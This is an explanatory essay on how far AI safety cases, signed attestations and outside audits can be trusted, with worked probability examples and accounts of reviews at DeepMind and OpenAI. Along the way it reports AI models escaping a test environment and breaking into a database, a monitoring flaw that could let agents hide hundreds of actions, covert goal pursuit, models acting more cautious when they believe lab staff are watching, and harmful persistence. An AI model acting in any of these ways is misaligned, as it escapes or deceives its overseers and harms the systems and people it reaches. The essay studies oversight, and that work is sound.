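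Unreliable reports also limit how much a better test can achieve. Even if every safe system passed and every unsafe one failed, 30% of the unsafe systems would still be reported as passing, so the buyer's belief could not rise above 800/860, or 0.93. An attestation adds little, however, when the reports are reliable. If only 5% of reports showed a pass regardless of the result, a pass on the strong test would raise the buyer's belief to 0.96 without an attestation and 0.97 with one.

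The share of unsafe systems that pass the test is the hardest number to obtain, and it can't be learned from a signature. The bank could estimate it by training a few versions of the adviser on bad advice and counting how many its test misses, although real faults may be subtler than planted ones.

Many safety engineers distrust this kind of arithmetic for whole safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer "low", "medium" and "high" to numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one viewed them positively. The bank should therefore use such figures to compare possible improvements, not to tell customers that the adviser is 97% safe.

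### Outsiders examine a DeepMind safety case

Much can go wrong in a safety case outside the test records, as a real example shows. Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of these.

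Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on DeepMind's safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise DeepMind for being unusually explicit and for publishing its tests. But they found no definition of "severe harm" in the case. It covered "internal deployment", and they could not tell whether this included all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to release the model.

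The reviewers also attacked the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, an erroneous software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents that involved no concealment, whereas DeepMind's argument concerned a model with bad intentions. Still, they show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks. Signing all of DeepMind's test results would not have fixed any of the problems the reviewers raised.

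### Why auditors should examine the whole company

The question of scope is broader than one safety case. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, argues that an audit can be right about the model it examined and still wrong about the company's risks. The paper describes four ways this happens:

- The auditor examines the best-known product, while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company.
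- The company changes the instructions, filters or tools around the model after the audit.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes one step in a long chain of automated actions.
- The public service is secure, but the company stores the model's weights carelessly. A thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards.

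An auditor therefore has to look at computing hardware and management as well as models. Records of how a company uses its processors can reveal an undisclosed large training run. Interviews can show whether staff follow the written release procedure or routinely work around it.

Internal use matters to a safety case because a model can do damage before any customer has access to it. In July 2026, OpenAI models that the public could not use escaped from a test environment and broke into a Hugging Face database, as Transformer reported in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. A safety case limited to released products would not have covered those models.

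The argument is convincing for companies that build frontier models. It applies less to the bank, which could reasonably audit one adviser and the staff who run it. Auditing a whole company also costs more and may leave auditors less attention for each part, so it should supplement tests of individual models, not replace them.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, so a high-level audit could still find that a company's safeguards are poor.

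| Level | Access | Reliance on company statements | Time span | Resistance to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Heavy | A few weeks to a few months | Finds glaring gaps, but not deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Some view of the models' internals, with logs, safety cases and staff interviews | Auditors mainly use direct evidence but assume that their samples are representative | Months | Finds negligence and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud |
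| 3, high | All models' internals, and authority to examine any process or decision | Little, though auditors assume that their monitoring works | Several years | Finds most concealment |
| 4, very high | Everything in level 3, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Almost none | Continuous | Designed to expose deliberate deception by a well-resourced company |

Attestations appear at both ends of this scale. At level 1, the company provides written attestations about its training, and the auditor mostly takes them on trust. At level 4, attested hardware and tamper-evident logs let auditors check such statements against records that would be very hard for the company to fake.

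The paper's rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4. In January 2026 it described levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible, but estimated that level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if companies and governments invested soon. It recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

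Some of the proposal's backers would gain from more audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that the institute Brundage founded to promote such audits has funding from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which helped develop the certificate for AI agents that American accountants are backing. Their potential gain is a reason to want outside estimates of the costs and benefits, but it does not weaken the argument about scope.

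### Auditors inside the labs

Companies have since begun to give outsiders access. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher at OpenAI examining the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The public received a broad summary instead of the 61-page report given to OpenAI.

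On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to using an outside auditor or evaluator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies or what independence requires, so a company could meet its commitment with a narrow audit that customers mistake for a general endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave this gap.

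Evaluators also have little time. The nonprofit SecureBio agreed to five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Four days is too short even for level 1. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups for longer pilots. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims about whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers, including that training did not encourage this and that no model has attempted it during internal use. This is close to an outside check of part of a safety case. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees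 Apollo may talk to and can limit the evidence Apollo publishes.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may tell readers so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the pilots but points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An auditor at level 2 would do that, for example by confirming that the company obeyed its release gate.

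Working inside a company may also affect the auditors. Lilian Edwards, a law professor interviewed for Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, called embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Embedding may also change how the models behave. Krywko reports that the research group Transluce found frontier models slightly more cautious when they believed they were talking to employees of an AI lab. An embedded auditor whom a model takes for an employee might therefore see better behaviour than customers do.

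### Is process evidence mere paperwork?

Attestations deserve some weight, although some critics would give them none. An attested pass on a strong test raised the buyer's estimate from 0.91 to 0.97, and before a release there is no customer evidence to use instead. The review of OpenAI's monitoring also shows that inspecting a process closely can uncover faults that matter. But the inspection found those faults, and a signed record that monitoring was on could have been accurate while agents still had a way to hide from the monitoring.

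The critics are right that many individual records add little. Suppose 95% of safe systems have a signed approval from a risk officer, but so do 90% of unsafe ones. The approval then raises the buyer's belief that a system is safe from 0.80 to only 0.81. Ten independent records of this kind would raise it to 0.87, about as much as one attested pass on the weak test. In practice they would raise it less, because a well-organised company tends to have all ten. As Barrett and colleagues explain, new evidence adds most when, given what the reader already has, it would be surprising if the claim were false.

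### Can it replace evidence from use?

OpenAI's experience in July shows why a company should not treat a thorough process as proof of good results. An unreleased model showed harmful persistence that the company's evaluations before internal deployment had missed. The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* reports that OpenAI discovered the problem during limited, monitored use, suspended access and built new tests from what it had seen. A complete set of signed evaluations would not have revealed the problem, but the process still helped because OpenAI had restricted and monitored the model's use and could stop it.

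The bank could do something similar by releasing the adviser to a few customers and having staff grade every answer. Suppose a safe adviser gives one seriously harmful answer in 10,000 and an unsafe one gives one in 1,000. The chance of seeing no seriously harmful answers in 3,000 would then be 74% if the adviser is safe and 5% if it is not. Such a result would raise the bank's belief that the adviser is safe from 0.80 to 0.98, provided the graders catch every seriously harmful answer and the conversations are independent. The bank would still need complaints and repayment records to learn whether customers came to harm.

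Gathering this evidence could harm customers, since an unsafe adviser would be expected to give about three seriously harmful answers during the trial. The bank can reduce the damage by having staff check each answer before the customer sees it. A developer whose model might help someone build a biological weapon cannot risk even one failure in a trial. It has to base its safety case on tests, hard limits and process evidence, and it should claim less confidence than the bank could after a successful trial.
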